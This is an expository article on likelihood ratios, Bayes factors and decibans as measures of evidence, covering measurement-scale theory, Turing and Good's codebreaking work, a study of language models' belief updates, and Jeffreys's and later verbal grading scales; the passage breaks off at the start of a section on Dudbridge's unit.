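# How likelihood ratios and Bayes factors are scaled, labelled and compared as evidence from evaluations

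## Likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and types of measurement scale

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict an observation. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A Bayes factor makes the same comparison when a hypothesis leaves a quantity unspecified, such as a success rate. Both measure evidence as the factor by which the observation should change the odds between the two hypotheses.

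Codebreakers relied on such ratios in the Second World War. Geneticists, forensic scientists and statisticians have used them since, and by 2026 evaluators of AI models were using them too. Several of these fields have turned the ratios into scales, with units and with words such as "moderate" or "strong" for ranges of values. People can use a scale to compare results, such as those from two AI tests, but some of these comparisons may be meaningless. Working out which are meaningful requires some probability theory and measurement theory.

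*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) dates the mathematics of the likelihood ratio to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. The term "Bayes factor" came much later from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing, although Turing said only "factor".

### An example with ten test items

Suppose evaluators want to find out whether an AI model can do a certain kind of task. They know from earlier models that a capable model passes each test item with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.2. A pass is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of capability. A failure has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4.

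The model takes ten items and passes seven. If the items are independent, meaning that for either kind of model the result on one item gives no information about the others, the ratios multiply. Seven factors of 4 and three of 1/4 multiply to 4⁴, or 256. The total score gives the same ratio. A capable model scores exactly 7 out of 10 in 20.1% of tests and an incapable one in 0.079%, and dividing the unrounded percentages gives 256.

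Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent. If two of the ten items were the same question in different words, a model that passed one would be sure to pass the other. The second pass should add no evidence, but multiplying would still increase the combined ratio by a factor of 4.

The ratio alone does not give the probability that the model is capable. For that the evaluators also need the prior odds, the odds between the hypotheses before the test. (Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1.) Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule in words:

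posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

For two exact hypotheses the Bayes factor is simply the likelihood ratio. In symbols, with hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. If the evaluators began with odds of 1 to 100 that the model was capable, seven passes in ten would raise the odds to 2.56 to 1, a probability of about 72%. If they began with odds of 1 to 10,000, the same result would raise the probability to only about 2.5%. In both cases the result multiplies the odds by 256. Kass and Raftery identify this factor with the evidence because it is the same whatever the prior odds.

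A high ratio does not show that either hypothesis is a good one. If a longer test gave 52 passes in 100, passes would outnumber failures by four, as before, and the ratio would again be 256. But a capable model should have passed about 80 items and an incapable one about 20, and the score is seven standard deviations from 80 and eight from 20. The pass rate is almost certainly near one half, and both hypotheses are wrong. Kass and Raftery interpret the Bayes factor in terms of predictive scores. For each observation, a hypothesis scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the two total scores, so it measures the hypotheses' relative success at prediction whether or not either is true.

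Logarithms are also convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor is called the weight of evidence. Its basic property, as Good sums it up in *Weight of Evidence*, is that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. A bit is a factor of 2 in the odds and a ban is a factor of 10. A deciban, a unit from wartime codebreaking, is a tenth of a ban, or a factor of about 1.26. In the example, each pass adds 2 bits and each failure subtracts 2, so the ten items yield 8 bits, or about 24 decibans. Adding this to the prior odds of 1 to 100, which are −20 decibans, gives about 4 decibans, equivalent to the odds of 2.56 to 1 found above.

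### When a hypothesis leaves something open

Evaluators will rarely know that a capable model passes exactly 80% of items. Suppose they keep the pass rate of 0.2 for an incapable model but assume only that a capable model's pass rate lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally plausible. They then work out the likelihood of a score of 7 at each possible pass rate and average the results, weighting each rate by its prior plausibility. Because the weights are equal here, every score from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11. Dividing 1/11 by the 0.079% for the incapable model gives a Bayes factor of about 116, less than half of the earlier 256.

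The ratio can also be calculated without averaging, by using the pass rate that fits the data best. Here that rate is 0.7 and the ratio is 339. However, this maximized ratio can never fall below 1, so it cannot support the exact hypothesis that the pass rate is 0.2. In *Absolutely Zero Evidence*, Vieland and Seok (2023) call this inability an "arguably fatal" flaw. For 2 passes in 10, the expected score for an incapable model, the best-fitting rate is 0.2 and the ratio is 1, which seems to favour neither side. The averaged version gives a Bayes factor of 0.30 for the same score, or 3.3 to 1 in favour of incapability.

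The word "prior" now refers to two different things, which are easy to confuse. The prior odds concern which hypothesis is true. They are not part of the Bayes factor, so readers can supply their own. The prior distribution concerns the unknown pass rate within a hypothesis. It is used in the averaging, so whoever computes the Bayes factor has to choose it, and a wider or narrower choice changes the result. Kass and Raftery see an advantage in this, because analysts can include what they know, and a drawback, because the distribution is hard to set when they know little.

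Authors use the terms differently. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, uses "likelihood ratio" for both quantities. Keeping the terms separate is safer, because only the ratio between two exact hypotheses does not depend on a prior distribution.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) argued that measurement takes several forms and that it is more useful to ask which form is being used. He distinguished the forms by how the numbers can be changed while still representing the same thing. The fewer changes a scale allows, the more comparisons its numbers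 support.

| Scale type | Examples | Meaningful comparisons | Changes that preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | hardness of minerals | order | any that keep the order |
| Interval | Fahrenheit, Celsius, calendar dates | order, differences | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
| Ratio | kelvin, length, mass | order, differences, ratios | multiplying by a positive constant |

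On an ordinal scale, a higher number means only that there is more of something. If judges rank a hundred photographs of faces by beauty, the difference in beauty between places 100 and 99 need not equal the difference between places 50 and 49.

Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures also support comparisons of differences. In an example from *Measurement and Meaning in Biology* (Houle, Pélabon and colleagues, 2011), the temperature rises from 8 to 10 °C in one hour and to 11 °C in the next. The first rise is twice the second, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 3.6 and 1.8 degrees. But 20 °F is not twice as hot as 10 °F. The same temperatures in Celsius are about −6.7 and −12.2 degrees, which don't have a ratio of two, because each scale's zero is set by convention. Zero on the Kelvin scale is the lower limit of temperature, so 20 K is twice as hot as 10 K.

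A comparison is meaningful if changing the units doesn't change whether it is true, so a false comparison can still be meaningful. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* reprints an example from Roberts, who claims to weigh twice as much as the elephant in the zoo. The claim is meaningful because it is false in both pounds and kilograms. "This room is twice as warm as the air outside" is not meaningful, because it may be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius.

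Applying this to evidence is not simple, because different measures give different answers about how much an item adds. In the ten-item example, suppose the first four items are all passes. The second pass moves the likelihood ratio from 4 to 16, and the fourth moves it from 64 to 256. By subtraction, the fourth pass added sixteen times as much as the second (192 against 12). By weight of evidence, each added 2 bits. By the change in probability, starting from even odds, the second pass added 14 percentage points and the fourth about 1, since, as Dudbridge notes, evidence moves a probability most when the probability is near one half. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, but it does not show which measure, if any, tracks the amount of evidence.

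Vieland and Seok suspect that people make assumptions about the Bayes factor's type of scale without noticing. They would bet that nearly everyone reads a change from 2 to 4 as smaller than a change from 4 to 20, which presupposes more than rank order. Yet the same people switch freely between Bayes factors and their logarithms, as if only the order mattered. Taking logarithms can turn a good scale into a "rubber" one, whose unit changes in size along the scale. For example, the step from 49 to 50 °F becomes about 0.02 in natural logarithms, while the step from 99 to 100 °F becomes about 0.01. Houle and colleagues are less worried about logarithms, provided that the original numbers form a ratio scale. A difference between logarithms then represents a ratio of the original values, which is meaningful if that ratio was of interest.

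The scale type of a measurement therefore depends on what it is used for. Houle and colleagues show that this is true even of body length. If female guppies choose mates by length, length is on a ratio scale. If a biologist uses length as a stand-in for "size", and volume would have done as well, ratios of lengths are still meaningful but differences are not. Similarly, 256 has an exact meaning as a multiplier of odds, but treating it as an amount of evidence needs a separate argument.

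Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's types of measurement scale to guide the design of statistical software, and argue that this use overlooks both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Stevens conceded that banning averages of ordinal data would probably serve no good purpose, since such averages often lead to fruitful results. For evidence scales, the types serve the more modest purpose of clarifying what someone commits to by calling one result twice as strong as another.

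### Meanings of "absolute"

People who hope for a dependable scale of evidence sometimes call it absolute, after the absolute temperature scale. The word has at least three meanings, and a scale that is absolute in one sense may not be absolute in the others.

"Absolute" can mean that a scale starts at a natural zero. In this sense every ratio scale is absolute, including length, although Vieland and Seok would reserve the word for scales whose zero can only be found with a theory. Zero length needs no investigation, whereas the existence of a lowest temperature was far from obvious before physicists looked for it.

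In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale with a constant unit but no natural zero. The best thermometers of his day marked equal degrees by the equal expansion of air, so their scale depended on how one kind of substance behaves. Thomson instead used the theory of heat engines, which holds that the work a perfect engine can get by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. He defined his degree so that a unit of heat descending through one degree yields the same work anywhere on the scale. He described this characteristic property as "all degrees have the same value", which makes the unit constant without requiring a zero. The 1848 scale had no lowest temperature. In a footnote, Thomson equated infinite cold with −273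 degrees on the air thermometer, a point that no finite temperature on his own scale could reach. Only his later scale, the one now in use, has both a constant unit and a natural zero.

In measurement theory, "absolute" has a third, stricter meaning, which is that the scale cannot be rescaled at all. Houle and colleagues give probability as the example, because doubling every probability would leave numbers that are not probabilities. The Kelvin scale is not absolute in this sense, because we could choose a larger degree. A likelihood ratio used as a multiplier of odds is absolute, because replacing 256 with 512 would give the wrong posterior odds, but its logarithm can be rescaled, for example from bits to decibans. An absolute scale is not necessarily a good measure of evidence. A p-value (the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed) is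 also a probability, but Vieland and Seok point out that it may not even rank results correctly by the evidence they provide.

Dudbridge seems to mean only that the likelihood ratio has a definite numerical value when he places it on "an absolute continuous scale". Comparing amounts of evidence across problems requires a scale that is absolute in a stronger sense, with both a natural zero and a constant unit.

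### Meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" is ambiguous too. In one sense it means fixing the meaning of a unit, so that a degree or a bit represents the same amount wherever it occurs. Vieland and Seok use the word this way, and they stress how slow the work was for temperature. Kelvin defined his degree by an ideal engine that no one could build, so he had to check his calculations against real gas thermometers, which seemed reliable but nobody could verify directly. Scientists used theory and instruments to improve each other in repeated rounds, without ever reaching certainty.

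Evans (2024) writes in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* that the strength of evidence depends on context and "needs to be calibrated". He imagines one item drawn at random from a million, and an observer who learns only that it belongs to a certain group of a thousand. For each member of the group, the probability of being the item drawn rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand. Evans would judge the strength of this evidence by how firmly one should now believe the hypothesis that a particular member was drawn, so he would call it weak. Someone who judges strength by the change in the odds would disagree, and calculation cannot settle which standard to use.

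Calibration in its other sense, empirical calibration, checks whether the ratios that a method reports match how often such results occur when the truth is already known. It rests on a consistency property that Good sets out, namely that learning that a weight of evidence came out at x is itself evidence of weight x. In the ten-item test, a score of 7 gives a ratio of 256, so it should occur 256 times as often among capable models as among incapable ones. If 100,000 of each took the test, about 20,000 capable models and about 79 incapable ones should score 7. Turing found a related check, that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. For a single item given to an incapable model, the expected factor in favour of the model being capable is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1.

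This kind of check can fail badly even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose that incapable models actually pass 40% of the items, perhaps because some answers are easy to guess. They will then score 7 in about 4.2% of tests, and the correct ratio for that score is 4.7 rather than 256. The evaluators would report 8 bits of evidence when they had just over 2.

A sound likelihood ratio can still vary widely when a test is repeated. Jenkins and Peacock (2011), in *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy*, found that the Bayes factor is a noisy statistic over many repetitions of an experiment. In the ten-item test, a capable model scores between 6 and 10 in 97% of repetitions, and the likelihood ratios for those scores range from 16 to more than a million, even though the model and the difficulty of the items stay the same.

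Empirical calibration can confirm that a reported value of 256 should multiply the odds by 256, but not that this multiplication is the same amount of evidence everywhere. That leaves three questions about any scale of evidence. The first is whether its makers chose the unit and the verbal labels from a theory, from data, or from their own sense of what counts as strong. The second is what zero means. The odds stay the same when a model passes five items out of ten and also when nobody has tested it, but it is not obvious that both cases should get the same number. The third is whether values can be compared between problems, so that 8 bits from a suite of programming tasks and 8 bits from a suite of chemistry questions are equal evidence.

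## The deciban, Turing and Good's unit of evidence

The deciban comes from Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where Alan Turing led the work to break the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. I. J. Good became his statistical assistant in 1941 and spent much of his later career developing and defending their measure of evidence. For decades, secrecy rules limited what he could say. *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) sets out the statistics but does not explain the codebreaking, which *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) reconstructs from declassified documents.

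### Scoring evidence in Banburismus

An Enigma machine replaced each letter of a message with another, and its wheels turned to change the substitution at every step. Naval operators chose three wheels from a set of eight and arranged them in one of 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways. The Bombe, a machine for finding Enigma settings, needed about 20 minutes to test one arrangement, or 112 hours for all of them. Turing invented a pencil-and-paper procedure, Banburismus, that could identify the right-hand wheel in favourable cases. That left 7 × 6 = 42 arrangements, which the Bombe could test in 14 hours.

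The codebreakers wrote one message above another and counted the places where the letters matched. If both machines had been in the same position at each place, identical letters in the original texts became identical letters in the cipher. The messages then matched as often as two passages of ordinary naval German do, in about 1 place in 17. In a wrong alignment, letters matched by chance, in about 1 place in 26. Each pair of messages had fifty possible alignments, up to 25 letters in either direction. The right one showed how far apart the right-hand wheels of the two machines had started. With enough of these distances, the codebreakers could work out which wheel was in the right-hand position, because most of the wheels moved their neighbour at a letter unique to that wheel.

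Each place in the overlap has a likelihood ratio. A match is (1/17)/(1/26) = 1.53 times as probable in the right alignment as in a wrong one, and a mismatch is (16/17)/(25/26) = 0.979 times as probable. The simplest version of the method multiplies these ratios along the whole overlap. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime guide for newcomers that stayed secret until 2012, Turing (2015) notes that such products can have thousands of factors, so he added logarithms instead. A match adds 1.85 decibans and a mismatch subtracts 0.093. Ten matches in an overlap of 100 letters therefore score 18.5 − 8.4, or about 10 decibans, a factor of 10 in favour of the alignment.

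Single letters rarely provided enough evidence. The right alignment has only about six matches per hundred letters on average, worth 2 decibans, and Enigma messages had at most 200 letters. Turing got more out of runs of consecutive matches. These are much more common in the right alignment than the rate for single letters would suggest, because whole words such as EINS (German for "one") sometimes fall above each other. Turing (2015), in *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions*, derives the full score. Apart from one negligible term, it is:

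log-odds of the alignment = prior log-odds + scores for the runs − (penalty per letter × length of the overlap)

He based the score for each length of run on counts of repeated sequences in messages that Bletchley Park had already decoded.

If one of the fifty alignments is right and the codebreakers know nothing more, the odds on each one start at 1 to 49, or −17 decibans. A score of 17 decibans makes the odds even, and the codebreakers carried forward the alignments that scored higher. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits Turing with the general method of adding up weights as evidence arrives. The analyst accepts a hypothesis when the total reaches an upper threshold and rejects it when the total falls below a lower one. Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently invented this method, called sequential analysis. It needs no verbal labels, and Good notes that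 how much evidence is enough depends on the prior odds and on what is at stake.

### The choice of unit

The ban is named after Banbury, where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. Turing divided it by ten, as acoustic engineers divide the bel into decibels, which gave numbers of a convenient size. In an example with invented statistics, he asks whether a man died of heart failure. The evidence is that the man died in bed (4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure), that his father died of heart failure (3.8) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Adding these scores to the prior odds of 1 to 4, or −6 decibans, gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

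When Good arrived, the entries on the Banbury sheets had a decimal place, such as 3.6. He proposed counting in half-decibans and rounding to whole numbers, so that most scores would have a single digit. He had calculated that the rounding would lose little information. According to Zabell, the change halved the time that Banburismus took.

Good also wrote in 1979 that a deciban or half-deciban is "about the smallest change in weight of evidence" that human intuition can perceive directly. He cited no experiment. In his later survey he compared the deciban with the decibel, which is roughly the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear, but this analogy is not evidence about judgement. An experiment would have to test whether people notice the same step everywhere on the scale. One deciban always multiplies the odds by 1.26, which raises a probability of 50% to 55.7% and a probability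 of 99% to 99.2%. Someone might well notice the first change and miss the second, in which case the deciban would not be a constant unit of perceived evidence.

### Good's argument that only one scale will do

The size of the deciban is a convention, but most of the scale's other properties are not. Zero means the odds have not changed, although some geneticists deny that this should count as zero evidence. The weights of independent items of evidence can be added together whatever the base of the logarithm.

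Good argues that anyone who accepts three requirements has to use this scale:

- The weight of an item of evidence depends only on how probable the item is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The prior probability of the hypothesis does not matter.
- The final probability of the hypothesis depends only on its prior probability and on the weight.
- The weight of two items together is the weight of one plus the weight of the other, assessed in the light of the one already counted.

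Suppose two items of evidence have equal weight. Since the prior probability and the weight determine the final probability, both items must move any given prior to the same final probability. By Bayes' theorem, this happens only if their likelihood ratios are equal. Good concludes that the weight must be an increasing function of the ratio. As evidence accumulates, the ratios multiply while the weights have to add, so the function must be a logarithm, the only kind of increasing function that turns multiplication into addition.

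The unit is constant because weights of evidence are required to add. Without that requirement, any increasing function of the ratio could measure evidence, including the ratio itself, on which each further pass in the ten-item test adds more than the last. Good finds additivity natural, and pictures weights in the two pans held by the goddess of justice. He proves that if amounts of evidence add, they are logarithms of ratios, but not that 6 decibans about a cipher and 6 decibans about a disease are the same amount of anything except change in log-odds.

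Philosophers have proposed other measures, each of which drops one of the requirements. Horwich suggested the rise in the hypothesis's probability and, like Mackie before him, the final probability divided by the prior. Both depend on the prior probability. Kemeny and Oppenheim divided the difference between the two likelihoods by their sum. Their measure does not depend on the prior, but its values are not additive. The table applies all four measures to a single pass in the ten-item test, using the test's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

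| Measure | Prior probability 50% | Prior probability 1% | Requirement dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | 6.0 decibans | 6.0 decibans | none |
| Rise in probability | 0.30 | 0.029 | no dependence on the prior |
| Final probability ÷ prior probability | 1.6 | 3.9 | no dependence on the prior |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.60 | 0.60 | additivity |

Good argues persuasively against measuring evidence by the rise in probability. A rise of 0.25 can take a hypothesis from 1/2 to 3/4, which needs 4.8 decibans, or from 3/4 to certainty, which no finite weight of evidence can do. His case against Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is weaker. One pass scores 0.6 on it and two passes score 0.88 rather than 1.2, so its scores don't add. But it always ranks evidence in the same order as the weight of evidence does, so the only reason to reject it is if you want amounts of evidence to add.

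The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, commenting on Good's survey, objected that the weight of evidence does not determine what anyone should believe. In his example, two coins each land heads half the time, but they land the same way up only one time in ten. Once an observer sees that the first coin has landed heads, the statements "both coins are heads" and "the second coin is heads" are equivalent, and both have a probability of 10%. But "both coins are heads" has risen from 5%, a weight of +3.2 decibans, while "the second coin is heads" has fallen from 50%, a weight of −9.5. Good replied that the statements began with different odds, so they needed different weights to end with the same odds. His answer removes the contradiction, but it means that a weight describes only a change in the odds and does not by itself show how probable a hypothesis now is.

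### Turing's theorem

Turing's result that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1 has a short proof. Suppose that H is true, H′ is false, and an experiment has possible outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on. Outcome Eᵢ occurs with probability P(Eᵢ | H), and it then gives a factor of P(Eᵢ | H′)/P(Eᵢ | H) in favour of H′. To find the expected factor, multiply each factor by its probability and add:

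Σ P(Eᵢ | H) × P(Eᵢ | H′)/P(Eᵢ | H) = Σ P(Eᵢ | H′) = 1

The probabilities under H cancel, which leaves the total probability of all outcomes under H′. (If some outcomes are possible under H′ but not under H, the sum is less than 1.)

A false hypothesis loses weight of evidence on average, even though its expected factor is 1. When an incapable model takes one test item, the expected weight in favour of capability is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 6, or −3.6 decibans. Rare results with very large ratios bring the average ratio up to 1. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 incapable models score 7 or more on the ten-item test, but they account for 88% of the average. The theorem also limits how often such misleading results can occur, which matters for e-values.

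Good recommended the theorem as a check on calculations, and it works equally well for computer programs. An analyst repeatedly simulates data from one hypothesis, computes the Bayes factor in favour of the other, and checks that the average is close to 1. Suppose a program correctly gives each pass a factor of 4 but skips failures, which is equivalent to giving them a factor of 1. The average for one item would then be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 instead of 1, which reveals the mistake. The theorem also holds for Bayes factors that average over a prior distribution. If every pass rate is equally plausible for a capable model, as in the earlier example, each of the eleven possible scores contributes 1/11 to the expected factor, for a total of 1.

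A few hundred simulated ten-item tests of incapable models are too few for this check. They will usually include no score of 7 or more, so the average factor will come out far below 1 even if the program is correct. It is safer to calculate the average exactly over all possible outcomes, or to check the program on tests of one or two items. Simulated data also test only the arithmetic, not the assumed pass rate. If incapable models pass 40% of items, as in the earlier example, the average factor per item is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 1.75, but the analyst will discover this only by testing real models already known to be incapable.

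Turing also worked out how much the weight of evidence varies when an experiment is repeated. If the weight in favour of a true hypothesis is normally distributed with a mean of μ decibans, its standard deviation is about 3√μ decibans. If the expected weight is 16 decibans, the standard deviation is about 12, so about one experiment in six will yield less than 4 decibans and about one in six more than 28. Good called the variance in Banburismus "disconcertingly large".

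### Language models' changes of belief in decibans

AI researchers took up the unit in October 2026. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge biological hypotheses, such as whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. A published experiment had tested each hypothesis directly, but the models did not see its result. They saw up to sixteen results from related experiments, added one at a time, and after each one stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers expressed each change in the stated log-odds in decibans. A model that moves from 50% to 80% has treated the new result as about 6 decibans of evidence.

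The full dataset has 96,000 hypotheses from three fields: the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and genetic variants linked to human traits. The researchers used 256 hypotheses from each field to test whether models changed their beliefs by the right amount. When a model raises its log-odds by 6 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be 6 decibans higher than in cases where the model started from a similar belief and barely changed it. A slope of 1 for justified change against stated change means that the two agree on average, and a lower slope means that the model overreacts.

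Every model overreacted. The open-weight model Qwen3 had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without first reasoning in text. Its changes of belief were about eight times as large, in decibans, as the outcomes justified. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to state accurate probabilities had the highest slope, 0.89, which was the only one statistically compatible with 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes in between. Another trained version, a classifier, made the most accurate forecasts overall but had a slope of only 0.41, so a model can forecast accurately without weighing each result correctly.

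A common unit also let the researchers compare different kinds of error. The order of a fixed set of results should not affect a model's conclusion, but the classifier favoured early results by about 1 deciban. The combined weight of a supporting result and a refuting one should equal the sum of their separate weights. The classifier missed this sum by 4.2 decibans, the untrained Qwen3 by 7.5, and two versions trained by reinforcement learning by less than 1. The classifier's error in combining results was therefore larger than its error from their order. In percentage points, the comparison would have depended on the models' starting probabilities.

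The models used the same unit, but their numbers were not interchangeable. On average, a change of 10 decibans by the untrained Qwen3 corresponded to a change of about 1.3 decibans in the actual odds, and the same change by the best-calibrated version corresponded to 8.9.

### Why codebreaking suited the scale

Turing's group had better grounds for taking a deciban at face value. Their hypotheses were exact, since an alignment was either right or wrong and they could say how often letters should match in each case. They could count letters and repeated sequences in decoded messages, and the number of possible settings often gave them the prior odds. They also soon found out whether they were right. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so a wrong solution could lead to a contradiction, and the final test was whether the message decrypted into readable German.

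Turing advised that probability theory is most effective when the codebreaker already understands the type of cipher and only has to find the key. He also gives a less favourable example, in which the cipher is unfamiliar. Three messages all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, and the codebreaker wants to know whether this is a rule. Turing puts the prior probability at 1 in 5 million, which he admits is partly "a complete guess". If the letters were random, the probability that all three messages would have VG there would be 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. The evidence for a rule is therefore worth 85 decibans. Adding this to the prior odds of −67 decibans gives final odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule.

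Turing then warns that the whole argument is "to some extent fallacious", because it allows for only two possibilities. The rule might instead apply on that day alone, or VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. The 85 decibans correctly compare a fixed rule with pure chance, even if there are better explanations that nobody has thought of.

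## Jeffreys's grades of evidence and later verbal scales

Harold Jeffreys, a professor of astronomy at Cambridge, developed Bayes factors independently of Turing, mostly for problems in geophysics. Scientists often can't test a hypothesis quickly, the way codebreakers could check a likely solution by trying to decrypt the message, and may work with a new hypothesis for years before anyone can confirm it. In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1948) also attached words to ranges of the Bayes factor, and several later scales revise his.

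### Grades at half powers of ten

Jeffreys tested a null hypothesis, typically that some effect is zero, against the alternative that it is not. He put the null hypothesis in the numerator of the ratio, so small values count against it. The table inverts his limits to give the ratio in favour of the alternative.

| Grade | Logarithm to base 10 | Ratio against the null hypothesis | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
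| 0 | below 0 | below 1 | null hypothesis supported |
| 1 | 0 to ½ | 1 to 3.16 | not worth more than a bare mention |
| 2 | ½ to 1 | 3.16 to 10 | substantial |
| 3 | 1 to 1½ | 10 to 31.6 | strong |
| 4 | 1½ to 2 | 31.6 to 100 | very strong |
| 5 | above 2 | above 100 | decisive |

Grades 1 to 4 each cover half a ban, or 5 decibans. Grade 0 covers all support for the null hypothesis, however strong. Later authors often use the same labels for support in either direction, so a ratio of 20 in favour of the null hypothesis is also "strong".

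In explaining his grades, Jeffreys wrote that odds of about 3 to 1 would hardly be worth mentioning in support of a new discovery. At 10 to 1 or more, "we can have strong confidence that a result will survive future investigation". He took 100 to 1 as the limit for rejecting the null hypothesis unconditionally, and thought that far higher odds would make no practical difference, since scientists would adopt the better-supported hypothesis anyway. He gave no figures for how many results at each grade had survived. He wrote that the ratio serves to grade how decisive the evidence is, which requires only an ordinal scale, and he denied that it is "a physical magnitude".

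The grades have some basis in existing practice. Jeffreys observed that users of significance tests speak of a p-value of 5% much as he would speak of a ratio of 3.16, and of a p-value of 1% as he would speak of a ratio of 10. The two sets of limits are close together for moderate numbers of observations but separate for very large ones. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every rate of heads equally plausible. Both 63 heads in 100 tosses and 5,129 heads in 10,000 have a p-value of about 1%, but the Bayes factor is 3.7 against a fair coin after the 100 tosses and 2.9 in favour of one after the 10,000. Jeffreys expected such conflicts to be very rare.

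Small samples limit which grades are possible. Six heads in six tosses, the most extreme result, give a ratio of 9.1 against a fair coin, just short of "strong". Three heads in six, the result that most favours a fair coin, give a ratio of only 2.2 for it.

Jeffreys did not think anyone needed to know the ratio precisely. He wrote that an error by a factor of 3 would seldom affect what a scientist did next. But a factor of 3 is almost a whole grade, and careless rounding can change the ratio by more than that. He gave the example of an effect reported as 5 ± 2 from 200 observations. Before rounding, it might have been 4.5 ± 2.5, which is grade 0, or 5.5 ± 1.5, which is grade 4. He therefore insisted on giving the uncertainty to two significant figures.

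### New limits and new words

Kass and Raftery restated the grades in 1995, merging "strong" and "very strong" for simplicity, and then proposed limits of their own. They took twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, because statisticians already use this scale for the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the best fits of two models. Their limits on it are 2, 6 and 10. These correspond to ratios of e, e³ and e⁵, which they rounded to 3, 20 and 150:

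- 1 to 3: not worth more than a bare mention
- 3 to 20: positive
- 20 to 150: strong
- above 150: very strong

The choice of logarithm explains why the limits are not powers of ten, but Kass and Raftery cite only their own experience for starting "strong" at 20 instead of 10. They say that probability already has a meaning in terms of betting, so such categories roughly describe scientific standards and do not calibrate the Bayes factor. They also accept that the standard depends on the setting. The forensic scientist Ian Evett, for example, had argued that forensic evidence alone could be conclusive in a criminal trial only if it made the odds of guilt at least 1,000 to 1.

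Steven Goodman, writing for doctors in 1999, used 5, 10, 20 and 100 as reference points, which Dudbridge lists as "weak", "moderate", "strong" and "very strong". The psychologists Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers stayed closer to Jeffreys's scale, rounding 3.16 to 3 and 31.6 to 30 and relabelling the five grades "anecdotal", "moderate", "strong", "very strong" and "extreme". According to StatLect's *Jeffreys' scale*, an online reference page, they replaced "substantial" with "moderate" because the old word sounded too decisive.

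These scales differ in step size as well as wording. Lee and Wagenmakers's steps are nearly equal, at about 5 decibans each. On Kass and Raftery's scale, the lowest grade covers 4.3 decibans and the next two cover 8.7 each. If Goodman's reference points mark the tops of his grades, the grades cover 7, 3, 3 and 7 decibans. The increase in weight of evidence from moving up one grade therefore depends on which scale is in use and where on it the move takes place.

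### Royall's urn

Experience is a weak basis for a general scale, because a geophysicist and a doctor may have different experience. The statistician Richard Royall offered a comparison that anyone can picture, which Dudbridge describes. An urn contains either all black balls or half black and half white, and someone draws balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. A black ball is certain in the first case and has a probability of ½ in the second, so each black ball drawn doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of an all-black urn. Three in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall called "fairly strong" evidence, and five give 32, which he called "strong".

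The urn translates any ratio into a number of black balls drawn in a row. A ratio of 1,000 is about ten balls. Each ball adds one bit, so the urn uses the same scale as the deciban with a different unit. But Royall based the verbal labels on his own reaction to three or five black balls, and a more cautious person might want eight before calling the evidence strong.

The number of balls also depends on the choice of urns, and Royall's "three black balls" applies to one particular pair. If 90% of the balls in the mixed urn were black, each black ball would multiply the ratio by only 1.11, and reaching 8 would take twenty of them. If 10% were black, a single black ball would give a ratio of 10. Dudbridge adds that a single white ball would rule out the all-black urn, however many black balls had been drawn before it. Few real tests can overturn a hypothesis so abruptly. Royall also held that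 a given ratio means the same in every problem, which the urn example illustrates but does not prove.

### Dudbridge's unit of 3.73

Dudbridge tried to derive a unit of evidence from Bayes' theorem. Evidence has a large effect on a probability near one half, and he looked for the point where that effect changes most sharply from large to small.

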